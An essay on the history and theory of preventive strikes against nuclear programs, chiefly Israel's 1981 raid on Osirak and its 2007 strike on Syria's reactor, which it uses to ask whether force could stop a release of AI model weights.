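# Preventive strikes on weapons programs, and whether they could stop the release of AI model weights

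## What a preventive strike needs, and what a weight release is

A preventive strike is an attack by a state to stop a rival from gaining a capability that does not yet exist or is not yet usable. Since the Second World War, the best-known targets have been nuclear programs. Schneider's *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995) lists Allied raids on German nuclear sites and heavy-water supplies, the American bombing of a Tokyo laboratory, an Iranian raid on Iraq in 1980, Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, seven Iraqi raids on Iran between 1984 and 1988, and the coalition bombing of Iraq in 1991. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of the attacks on Schneider's list happened during wars already under way. Peacetime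 attacks are much rarer, which may be why a historical review from the Wilson Center, an American research institute, finds very few cases in which states used force, or seriously considered it, to prevent proliferation.

Some developers of large AI models publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, for anyone to download. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect developers to release highly capable models this way if governments continue to regulate AI lightly. They think such models would drastically raise the risk from malicious users, for instance by helping them develop biological weapons. A government that shared this fear might wonder whether force, already used against reactors, could stop a model too.

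### Preventive and pre-emptive force

A pre-emptive strike hits an enemy that the attacker believes is about to attack. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, which opened the Six-Day War. The Royal Australian Air Force likewise describes a pre-emptive strike as a response to an obvious threat of attack, and a preventive strike as a way to keep an adversary from acquiring the means to attack. Most international lawyers accept force against a truly imminent attack as self-defense but reject it against a danger some years off. The two kinds of strike also require different intelligence. For a pre-emptive strike, intelligence officers must work out what the enemy will do in the coming hours or days, whereas for a preventive strike they must predict what a government will be able to do, and will want to do, years later.

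Officials and scholars often fail to distinguish preemption from prevention. The 2002 US National Security Strategy used "preemption" for both, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq was preventive. Schneider also writes of "preemptive counter-proliferation" when discussing raids on programs that had not yet produced a weapon.

Such raids are a form of counterproliferation, the policy of using active measures, including force, to stop others from acquiring a weapon. Defense Secretary Les Aspin gave the policy a program and a budget in December 1993, after the Gulf War had revealed how close Iraq was to a bomb. According to Schneider, Aspin's initiative aimed mainly to prepare American and allied troops to fight enemies who already had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and secondarily to disarm such enemies before they could use them. The US military has since narrowed its use of the term. The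 Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Combating Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2009) included interdiction, offensive operations, the elimination of weapons programs, and defenses against attack. Their *Joint Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2019) limited the term to actions against weapons that already exist. It put work against programs still in development under a new heading, "pathway defeat", which includes efforts to delay, disrupt or destroy them. Under that definition, a raid on an unfinished reactor is not counterproliferation, though writers outside the military still call it that.

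### Why a state would strike early

War is destructive, so two states that agree on who would win should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that they fail to do so in preventive wars because of a commitment problem. A state whose power is growing can offer its rival a fair deal today, but it cannot credibly promise to keep the deal once it is stronger, because no authority above states can enforce the promise. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while its odds are still good, even if it doesn't expect an attack, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later. For example, a neighbor with a nuclear weapon might get its way in every dispute without ever using the weapon.

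Fearon puts this into a simple model in which two states divide a prize in every period. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ now and with a higher probability p₂ from the next period on. Both states discount the future by a factor δ, and a war would cost the declining state c. The declining state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

or, roughly, when its expected loss of power is large compared with its cost of fighting. Suppose the rising state's chance of victory is 30% this year and 60% from next year, that δ is 0.9, and that a war would cost the declining state two years' worth of the whole prize. Counting one year of the prize as 1, fighting now is worth 5 to the declining state. A permanent 60–40 split in its favor would be worth 6, and the rising state would also do better under that split than in a war. But next year the rising state could demand 80% and get it, since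 the declining state would by then gain nothing by fighting. Even if the rising state gave up the entire prize this year, the declining state would end up with only 2.8, so it attacks.

In the model, a rising state can avoid an attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. A government that ships enriched uranium abroad does something similar.

Fearon doubts that preventive logic alone produced the First World War, but he thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk war. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind pre-emptive attacks and disputes over things that shift future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia at the time of Munich. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, whose work is discussed in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, challenge the theory more sharply. They argue that if everyone could see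 a state arming, the threat of an attack would usually be enough to stop it. Preventive war would therefore also require uncertainty about whether the rival is arming, and could fall on a state that is not. Their main case is Iraq in 2003, where the Bush administration believed in a nuclear program that did not exist. This version of the theory is more useful to anyone considering a strike because it makes the quality of intelligence central.

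### Five tests

A motive for striking early does not mean that the strike will work. Schneider gives leaders eleven questions to answer before they attack, among them whether they have located the key targets precisely, whether the enemy is on the threshold of having the weapon, and whether their own country would be safe from retaliation. A shorter list of five is enough to compare cases as unlike as a reactor and a computer file:

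- Location: can the attacker find the target?
- Timing: does the attacker know when to act?
- Bottleneck: is there one thing whose loss stops the program?
- Reconstitution: how fast can the target state rebuild the program, at the same site or another?
- Response: what will the target state do in return?

The first two tend to conflict. Early in a program, there is little evidence of a weapon. By the time the evidence is good, the weapon may be nearly finished, or the material for it may already be stored elsewhere.

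The third comes from the planning of air campaigns. The Washington Institute, an American think tank on the Middle East, describes "bottleneck" targeting as a search for the element that would be hardest to replace. This works only if such an element exists and the attacker has identified it correctly. Even then, rebuilding can begin the next day. Michael Eisenstadt, writing about Iran for the same institute, expects a government to try again after a strike, perhaps in small hidden plants or deep underground, so the attacker may have to carry out further strikes for months or years. A raid therefore delays a program, and the value of the delay depends on what happens during it.

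In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps tested whether fear of the response deters attackers, using every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor that of international condemnation deterred attackers. States were more likely to attack when they believed that the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. This suggests that frightened governments will accept the risk of a response, but the response can still harm them. It can also take forms other than a counterattack, such as pursuing the weapon in secret and with more money.

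### Two routes to bomb material

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is usually getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium for its core. Each material is made in a different kind of plant, and the two kinds pose very different problems for an attacker.

Plutonium comes from a reactor. Inside the fuel, atoms of uranium-235 split and release neutrons. Some of these neutrons hit atoms of uranium-238, the more common form of uranium, which turn into plutonium over the following days. Operators later remove the spent fuel, let it cool, dissolve it and separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. A reactor can't produce a bomb without reprocessing, which is one reason *The Osirak Fallacy*, an essay on the 1981 raid, describes Iraq's reactor as incapable of producing one on its own. Attackers have still targeted reactors. A reactor is large and takes years to build,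 whereas the Washington Institute's analysts thought Iran could do its reprocessing in small plants that might go undetected for much of their short lives.

A government that means to bomb a reactor also has a strong reason to do so before the reactor goes critical, which is when it first sustains a chain reaction. Until then, the reactor has produced no plutonium and contains little dangerous radioactivity. Afterwards, bombing it could spread radioactive material over the people who live nearby.

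The other route is enrichment. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. A conversion plant turns the uranium into a compound that becomes a gas when warmed, and the gas goes into centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin at high speed. The heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, leaving the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge achieves very little, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in series and in parallel. Uranium is considered highly enriched at 20% uranium-235 or more, and weapons typically use about 90%. Getting from natural uranium to 20% takes far more centrifuge time than getting from 20% to 90%, so a country with a stock at 60% is close to having bomb material.

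An enrichment plant is a harder target than a reactor in nearly every way. The machines can sit in an ordinary hall or under a mountain, and the workshop that made them can make more. The enriched uranium is compact enough to move by truck. *Osirak Redux?*, an article in the journal International Security about a possible Israeli attack on Iran, lists three critical facilities there: a conversion plant, an enrichment plant, and a heavy-water plant with its associated plutonium reactor.

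### Weights, training and release

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very long calculation. It turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and predicts the next word or piece of a word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone who has the file containing them and enough hardware can run the model.

The weights start out random. During a training run, thousands of chips process an enormous amount of text for weeks or months. The model predicts the next word at each point in the text, and the software compares the prediction with the actual word, calculates how a small change in each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. Hardware often fails during such a long run, so engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which training can resume.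 If a fire or bomb destroyed the data center in the tenth week, the developer might lose only the work since the last checkpoint, as long as a copy existed elsewhere and other chips were available.

Post-training follows the main run. It is a shorter stage in which developers train the model on examples of good answers and reward it for completing tasks correctly. This turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions. It also makes it harder to say when a model is finished, because a model at the end of its main run is not quite ready for use, but anyone who obtained the weights at that point could do the post-training themselves.

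Training takes a great deal of compute, meaning chips and the time they run. Barnett and Scher think that as long as the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, rival states can probably see one another's AI projects and could sabotage them. They warn that this could change.

To release a model's weights and make it an open-weight model, the developer only has to put the file on a public site. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary consumer disk and takes hours to copy over a fast connection.

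Nobody can recall such a file once others have it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off a user or withdraw the model, but a downloaded copy is as good as the original and works without any contact with the developer. Deleting the original upload doesn't remove the other copies, and their owners can pass them on. There is no complete list of those owners that a court or an air force could use. The owners can train the model further, including to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests, and they need far less hardware to run it than the developer needed to train it. Their copies would still work if the developer's data center were destroyed.

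The commitment problem also changes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states racing toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It concludes that their inability to make binding promises adds to the risk of war before one of them builds it. A rival can watch uranium leave a country, but a government that handed over a file of weights could not easily show that it had kept no copy. Once the weights are public, everyone who downloads them gains the new strength, and no single government could promise restraint on their behalf.

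A reactor is a building, whereas releasing model weights means copying a file. Which of the five tests for a strike on a reactor also apply to a weight release?

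## Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981

Advocates of preventive strikes cite Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor more often than any other case. The attack, on 7 June 1981, lasted less than two minutes, and Israel suffered no casualties. Many American officials later credited it with preventing Saddam Hussein from having a nuclear weapon before the 1991 Gulf War, and Dick Cheney, the defense secretary during that war, thanked the pilots for making the job easier. The bombs destroyed the reactor, but historians still argue about whether they delayed an Iraqi weapon.

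### The French sale and the first attacks

Iraq acquired a Soviet research reactor in 1968 and a year later signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, writes that Iraq began to consider a nuclear weapon as early as 1971 because it feared Israel's nuclear arsenal. Around the end of 1974, Iraq began negotiating with France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France would not supply one, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor and a smaller companion. The larger reactor was an Osiris model, which sits in a pool of ordinary water, and the name "Osirak" combines Osiris and Iraq. That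 September Saddam, then vice president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", whatever its declared purpose.

Israel spent seven years on diplomacy and covert action before it bombed the reactor, according to Ford's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2005). These efforts did not stop France from selling the reactor to Iraq. In 1977 the Israeli government formally raised its concerns with France. It also proposed joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear sites to Iran that year, according to Fuhrmann, but Iran, then still under the Shah, declined. Israeli agents planted a false laser patent to mislead Arab researchers, and in April 1979 they set off explosions at a French plant, damaging the two reactor cores awaiting shipment. They may also have killed three engineers who worked for the Iraqi program, an Egyptian in Paris and two Iraqis.

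Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980. Days later, Iranian F-4 Phantoms returning from another bombing raid attacked the reactor site at Tuwaitha, just outside Baghdad. They did only minor damage, but Iraq then kept IAEA inspectors out for some months, saying the building was unsafe. Some French technicians stayed and could still reach the uranium fuel, and the IAEA later accounted for all of it.

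By then Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, had also taken over the defense ministry, which Ford thinks reduced the dissent the cabinet heard. The heads of military intelligence and of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, both pressed Begin to call off the raid. He sent eight F-16s anyway, which flew in very low and destroyed the larger reactor. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. The policy behind the raid, that Israel would not let a hostile neighbor build a reactor that threatened its survival, became known as the Begin Doctrine.

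### A deadline that everyone could see

The day after the raid, the Israeli government said that the reactor would have gone critical in early July or early September 1981. It said that no Israeli government could have bombed the reactor after that, because radioactive fallout would have reached the people of Baghdad.

An attacker can anticipate a date like this because a reactor takes years to build, the supplier delivers fuel under a contract, and, at Osirak, foreign technicians (hundreds of them, by one estimate) worked on the site. Even with spies inside the program, Israel could not tell which of two months would be the deadline, but it only had to attack before the earlier one.

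The deadline may have been less firm than Begin's government suggested. Richard Wilson, an American physicist who inspected the wreck in December 1982, rejected the claim that bombing a working Osirak would have spread fallout over Baghdad. Israel also had an election due on 30 June, and Ford argues that the raid served a domestic political purpose as well as a military one.

Startup was also a poor deadline to use. Bombing the reactor after that date would have been more dangerous for civilians, but the date was a poor guide to when Iraq would have a bomb. Iraqi engineers would still have needed to run the reactor long enough to make the plutonium, separate it chemically and design a weapon around it. Even by Israel's own estimate of the reactor's output, making the plutonium alone would have taken more than half a year.

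Because Israel attacked before the reactor started up, the raid also did not destroy the fuel. France had already shipped about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93%. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq still had this uranium when the Gulf War began in 1991, along with almost 14 kilograms of enriched uranium from Russia. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had begun a crash program to turn these stocks into a single bomb. Some UN inspectors thought it could have produced a device by mid-1991. Reiter thinks it would have taken longer, since Iraq had not yet built the centrifuges needed to enrich the Russian fuel further or solved several problems of bomb design. Enriched uranium that survives bombing has been a much larger worry since the 2025 strikes on Iran.

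### Could Osirak have made a bomb?

Fuel that is 93% uranium-235 contains very little uranium-238, the form that turns into plutonium. To make useful amounts of plutonium at Osirak, the Iraqis would have had to put 15 to 20 extra uranium elements into the core and surround it with a "blanket" of more uranium. Even then, a reactor of this type leaves few spare neutrons for making plutonium. Reiter collected estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made. Dividing five kilograms, roughly the least that a sophisticated bomb requires, by each estimate shows how far apart they are.

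| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA (1983) | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists (1979) | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was more skeptical than any of these, estimating that Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to produce enough plutonium for one warhead. Iraq may also have needed more than five kilograms to build a bomb. The CIA acknowledged that a uranium blanket could raise output to 10 kilograms a year, but strongly believed that Iraq would have struggled to build one without the French or the IAEA noticing.

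Reiter's main argument is that Iraq would have struggled to divert plutonium without being detected. Diverting enough for a single weapon would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods, each weighing up to 20 kilograms, in and out of the pool. French technicians were always on site and filed daily reports. IAEA inspectors were to come every two to four weeks, probably with cameras running in between. Since making plutonium uses more fuel than ordinary research does, France would have noticed the extra demand and could have ended the project by refusing to send more. France was already planning to replace the 93%-enriched fuel with a new type called Caramel, enriched to only about 7%, too low for a bomb core.

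Critics, including the former IAEA official Roger Richter, did not believe the inspections would have worked. Iraq had shut inspectors out in 1980, and in January 1981 it imposed a wartime blackout that would have made any cameras useless. Reiter replies that Iraq could not run the reactor without foreigners, who would have seen what was going on.

Later findings by UN inspectors support both sides a little. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, by two of those inspectors, Davis and Kay, reports that from 1988 Iraq cheated at its smaller Soviet reactor, which stood in the same complex and was under IAEA inspection, by secretly making and separating a few grams of plutonium. In the 1980s Iraq also built several generations of enrichment equipment at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors checking declared nuclear material there never found. A few grams is far less than five kilograms, so this doesn't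 refute Reiter, but it does suggest that inspectors could miss a good deal. The French technicians' right to be at Osirak also lasted only until 1989. Reiter's case is therefore strong for the early 1980s but weaker for the end of the decade, when Iraq might have had a working reactor and fewer foreigners watching it.

### The secret program

Iraq wanted to rebuild Osirak, and Saudi Arabia agreed to help pay for it, but France eventually declined. Meanwhile, in September 1981, Saddam brought Jafar Dhia Jafar back to work on the nuclear program, which Jafar later ran. Jafar was Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, and the regime had imprisoned him in 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. By Jafar's account, Saddam said that Iraq would need a deterrent against Israel and that the goal was now to build it in secret. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that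 IAEA inspectors would keep visiting Tuwaitha and confirming that the reactor was in ruins.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used several new Iraqi sources to reconstruct this history and found that the raid led Iraq to start a covert nuclear weapons program, but also forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. Ten years later, despite what she calls gross inefficiencies, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon. She concludes that preventive attacks can raise the long-term risk that the target state will acquire nuclear weapons.

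Other evidence points the same way, although much of it comes from the same group of people. Lewis (2005), in *Osirak Revisited*, went through Reiter's footnotes and found Iraqi scientists unanimous that Osirak had not been part of a secret weapons program and that the real effort began within days of the raid. They had an obvious motive for saying so, because it made the bomb program look like Israel's fault. Davis and Kay heard much the same from Jafar in 1991, detected a "we hadn't cheated yet" flavor in it, and considered Iraq's real intentions for Osirak unknown. But the scientist Khidhir Hamza dated Saddam's order to build a weapon to December 1979, and Reiter accepts this. The raid probably turned a vague ambition into an organized program with its own leadership and money, but it is much less certain that Saddam would have left the ambition vague if Israel had not attacked.

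The new program tried several ways of enriching uranium. The most important was electromagnetic separation, which American engineers had used in the Second World War to enrich uranium for the first atomic bombs. It gives uranium atoms an electric charge and sends them through a strong magnetic field. Uranium-235 is lighter than uranium-238, so its path bends more sharply and collectors can catch the two separately. The method is slow and uses a great deal of electricity, and foreign experts had largely stopped considering that anyone might try it. Iraq had cheap power, unclassified American data from the 1940s, and good engineers, who added modern computer controls.

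They designed the main plant, at Tarmiya on the Tigris, for 70 large separators. Eight were running when the war began in January 1991, and workers were assembling another 17. The Iraqis said the plant had by then produced about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 4%. At full capacity it could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Iraq was also building a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat in the north. It had used technology from West Germany to get one gas centrifuge working by August 1990 and had plans for a thousand. Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, though they could not say whether Tarmiya would ever have worked as designed.

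### How much did the program grow?

Accounts of the raid's aftermath often repeat that the Iraqi program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Reiter's sources for these figures are Jafar's memoir and a television interview with Hamza, who had by then defected. CNN broadcast the interview in February 2003, a few weeks before the United States invaded Iraq.

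Hamza is a poor witness. Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law and a fellow defector, called Hamza a professional liar and said some of his documents were fake. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had once written an article with Hamza, came to think Hamza had started exaggerating. Two former American officials, Richard Perle and James Woolsey, took Hamza's side.

The later pair of figures has better support than this suggests. Kay told the US Senate in October 1991, more than eleven years before the CNN interview, that the program had employed 7,000 scientists. Davis and Kay add 20,000 workers and value the equipment and personnel at $5–10 billion for 1981 to 1991. Hamza may have been repeating a number that was already familiar.

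The starting figures have no such backing. It is also unclear whether the $400 million was a yearly budget or a total, so the 25-fold increase in money may compare two different things. Some of the growth also came from the change of method. A government needs few scientists of its own to buy a reactor from France, but thousands to design and build enrichment plants in secret. The program certainly became much bigger, but the ratio is a bad measure of how much more Saddam wanted a bomb after the raid.

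### What the 1991 war revealed

Israel knew exactly where Osirak was, but it remained unaware of Iraq's later nuclear efforts through most of the 1980s, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2005).

The United States and its allies did little better in 1991, despite having far more aircraft and reconnaissance. Their analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory. Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building there, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying equipment out of it. The coalition sent heavy bombers to destroy Tarmiya and its twin at Ash Sharqat only after seeing this reaction. Another site, Furat, was never hit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991), the Pentagon explained afterwards that planners had thought it was a general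 industrial plant.

Forty-three days of bombing failed to destroy the program. UN inspectors ended it by searching building by building, with the right to enter, but they also struggled. Iraqi crews buried the separators' huge magnets, dug them up again and drove them around the country on trucks. In June 1991, while guards kept the inspectors at the gate of a military compound, they photographed a convoy of about a hundred trucks leaving from the back, and plainclothes security men shot at the photographers. An electrical engineer who had worked on the separators fled the country and helped the inspectors understand what they were seeing. That September, The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) still listed separator parts and machine tools that investigators believed existed but had not found.

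### The case for success

The best argument for the raid is that Iraq still had no bomb a decade later. Ford estimates that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by at least five to ten years. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, recalls that Israel claimed at least a decade, and the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak later spoke of as many as 15 years. On this view, without the delay Saddam would have had a nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait, and the United States might have been much more reluctant to drive the Iraqi army out.

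Jeremy Tamsett made the most careful version of the argument that the strike hindered Iraq's weapons program, in 2004. Tamsett says that by destroying the reactor, Israel forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which had engineering and supply problems that Iraq never solved. Enrichment also tied up people and money that Iraq might otherwise have used for a hidden plutonium reactor.

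Reiter has several answers. Tamsett assumed that Osirak could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times as much as even the Israelis estimated. Iraq did plan a hidden reactor, starting in 1985, probably in reaction to the raid, but the plan never got beyond theoretical studies. The enrichment program was making progress, and Albright estimated that it would have yielded enough uranium for two bombs by 1995. But by 1991 Iraqi scientists had still not solved the problems of making a working weapon, such as shaping the explosives that squeeze the core. They would have needed to solve these problems whether they used plutonium or uranium, so Iraq would probably have had no bomb in 1991 even if Israel had never attacked.

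If this last point is right, Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 is not evidence that the raid worked or that it was useless. Reiter's argument depends on inspectors and French suppliers doing their jobs for ten years, under a dictator who had already locked the inspectors out once. An Israeli government in 1981 could reasonably have refused to rely on that. But the program that replaced Osirak was larger, and no inspectors monitored it. Iraq was perhaps two or three years from having the material for a bomb when Saddam's invasion of Kuwait led to the war that ended the program. Israel had no part in the decision to invade and could not have planned on it. Braut-Hegghammer, writing in 2010 about a possible attack on Iran, asked what the time gained by a raid would be used for. She saw three options afterwards (more strikes, containment or regime change) and thought that Iraq's history after 1991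 counted against all of them.

### Was Osirak typical?

In a statistical analysis of their cases, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that an attack, or a serious plan for one, was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the state seeking the weapon had a highly autocratic government, and when the two states had opposed foreign policy interests. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran their code on the original data and got the same result for violent conflict (a coefficient of 2.84 with a standard error of 1.01), which confirms the calculation but does not test the theory.

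Osirak was an ordinary case in terms of motive. Iraq was a dictatorship that had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. Fuhrmann contrasts Iraq with Algeria, which may also have wanted a bomb and was unfriendly to Israel, but had never fought a major war against it. Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors.

Israel was unusual in carrying out its attack. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear program, even with tactical nuclear weapons, and the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's in 1994. None of these governments attacked, in several cases because they feared the war or condemnation that might follow.

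States carried out 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks appear to have delayed the target's program only modestly. The wartime attacks achieved less, because aircraft often missed or planners didn't know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before a weapon was near, which is also when an attacker has the weakest case in international law. These findings rest on few cases. Fuhrmann describes only two of the raids as bolts from the blue, Israel's on Osirak and its attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007, so anyone who cites the peacetime record to support another raid is relying largely on Osirak.

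### Osirak on the five tests

Israel's raid on the reactor did well on most of the tests, but the program Iraq built afterwards would have scored very differently.

| Test | The reactor in 1981 | The secret program, 1981–1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Known to everyone, including its French builders | Hidden from Israel for most of the decade; partly missed in 1991 |
| Timing | Startup expected in July or September 1981 | No visible deadline |
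| Bottleneck | One large reactor that Iraq could not replace | Several enrichment methods and a duplicate of the main plant |
| Reconstitution | Never rebuilt | Under way within three months of the raid |
| Response | No direct military retaliation; a secret weapons program | Missile attacks on Israel during the 1991 war |

The response to the 1981 raid was mild in the short run, partly because Iraq was busy fighting Iran. The UN Security Council condemned Israel, with the United States voting in favor. Libya tried but failed to interest Iraq and the Soviet Union in a retaliatory attack on Dimona. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, but none did any harm.

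The raid scored high in large part because Iraq had bought the reactor abroad. The sale made the reactor publicly known, the French contract set its schedule, and Iraq could not build a replacement itself when France refused to. But the scientists were Iraqi, and nearly all of them survived the raid and were given a new assignment afterward.

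## Syria's reactor, 2007

Early on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a large building that housed a nearly finished nuclear reactor in a desert canyon near the Euphrates, in the Syrian province of Deir ez-Zor. Syria had been building the reactor in secret with North Korean help. Writers often call the site al-Kibar, after the nearest town. Israel had always known where Osirak was, whereas American analysts had found the Syrian building on satellite images by 2006 but didn't learn until 2007 that it contained a reactor.

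### What the satellites missed

Senior American officials explained the intelligence to reporters seven months after the raid, in a session published as *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). US agencies had long known that North Korean nuclear officials were dealing with senior Syrians. By 2003 the agencies judged that the contacts were probably nuclear, but they did not know what the two countries were working on or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project somewhere around Deir ez-Zor. They searched satellite images of the region and found a large building they could not identify. In the only good older images, the building's exterior was already complete.

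The building's exterior showed almost nothing of its purpose. Analysts looked for a heavy electricity supply, large ventilation equipment and, above all, a cooling system, and saw none of them. The Syrians had put thin outer walls and a false roof around the reactor hall, which hid its resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The canyon concealed the building, and an earth bank blocked the view from the canyon floor. Pipes were to carry river water to an underground tank at the site. A satellite image can show that a building exists without showing what it is for, which is also a problem with data centers.

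In the spring of 2007 the agencies obtained dozens of handheld photographs, taken inside and outside the building at different stages of construction. They showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel and, on top of the vessel, tubes for fuel and control rods arranged much like those at Yongbyon. To confirm that the photographs showed the right building, analysts followed features from one photograph to the next, from a crawlspace to a wall, a window, and a ventilation duct coming out of the window. The same duct appeared in the satellite image. Analysts also considered other uses for the site. It had no power lines for sending out electricity, no turbines or fuel tanks for an oil-fired power station, and no pipes leading to fields. Syria already had better facilities for research.

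The American officials would not say who had obtained the photographs. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) recounts a New Yorker investigation by David Makovsky, according to which Mossad agents broke into the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, in early March 2007. Othman was at an IAEA meeting, and the agents copied the contents of his computer in less than an hour. In another account, Israeli agents planted spyware on a Syrian official's laptop in a London hotel that July, which would be too late to explain photographs the Americans had in the spring.

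Syria had taken great care to keep the project secret. Mohammed Suleiman, the general who ran it, distrusted electronic communications so much that he sent his messages on paper by motorcycle courier, in envelopes sealed with wax. If Makovsky is right, these precautions failed because one official kept photographs on his computer.

The reactor was a gas-graphite one, the type Iraq had wanted from France in the 1970s. Graphite slows the neutrons, which allows the reactor to run on natural uranium, and carbon dioxide carries away the heat. Plutonium builds up in the fuel itself, without the extra uranium that Iraq would have had to add at Osirak. The Americans thought the reactor was about the size of Yongbyon's, which NTI, an American nonproliferation group, puts at 25 megawatts. Such a reactor makes a little under a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat, so a 25-megawatt one could make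 6 or 7 kilograms in 300 days, enough for at least one bomb.

### Six months to act

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1997 | Syria and North Korea probably begin nuclear cooperation |
| 2001 | Construction probably begins |
| 2003 | US agencies judge the contacts to be probably nuclear |
| 2005 | Indications point to the Deir ez-Zor region |
| 2005–2006 | Analysts find the building on satellite images |
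| Early March 2007 | Israeli agents copy the photographs in Vienna |
| 8 March 2007 | Mossad's chief, Meir Dagan, briefs Prime Minister Ehud Olmert |
| Early August 2007 | Syria finishes the outside of the cooling-water system |
| 6 September 2007 | Israel bombs the reactor |

Israel attacked 182 days after Dagan's briefing. The Americans became certain somewhat later than the Israelis because they had to check the photographs first. The two governments knew what the building was for only during roughly the last six months of about six years of construction. If the agents had reached the computer a year later, the reactor might already have been running.

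No one knew exactly how much time was left, either. According to Al Majalla, Amos Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007, said in a 2026 interview that Israel had estimated the reactor would begin operating in about two months. If he meant two months from March, the estimate was too short, because the reactor still contained no fuel in September.

The Americans watched the cooling system instead. Once the pipeline and pump house looked complete in early August, the officials said, the Syrians had no more visible work to do before starting the reactor. Weeks or months of testing probably remained, but the Americans had to assume that it could start at any time. Israel had known in which months Osirak might start. In Syria the last visible sign came a month before the raid, and after that a satellite could not have shown how close the reactor was to starting.

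### Why Bush declined

Olmert asked the United States to destroy the reactor. President George W. Bush strictly limited how many people knew about the reactor and had the CIA lead the assessment. According to the briefing, the agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for about a decade. They had medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this particular reactor, and that confidence rose after the raid. They had low confidence that the plutonium was meant for weapons.

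"Low confidence" described the amount of evidence. The officials did believe that Syria wanted a bomb, because they could think of no other reason to accept the cost and political risk of such a reactor. But they had found no work on weapon design and no reprocessing plant near al-Kibar to extract the plutonium. One official said that earlier experience had taught the agencies to distinguish evidence from assessment. The official was probably referring to the mistaken belief before the 2003 war that Iraq had a nuclear program.

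In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), Bush says he told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons program. His administration preferred to expose the reactor and use diplomacy, backed by the threat of force, to make Syria dismantle or permanently disable it. Olmert thought this was too weak. Israel decided to attack on its own, and the officials insisted that it had neither asked for nor received American approval.

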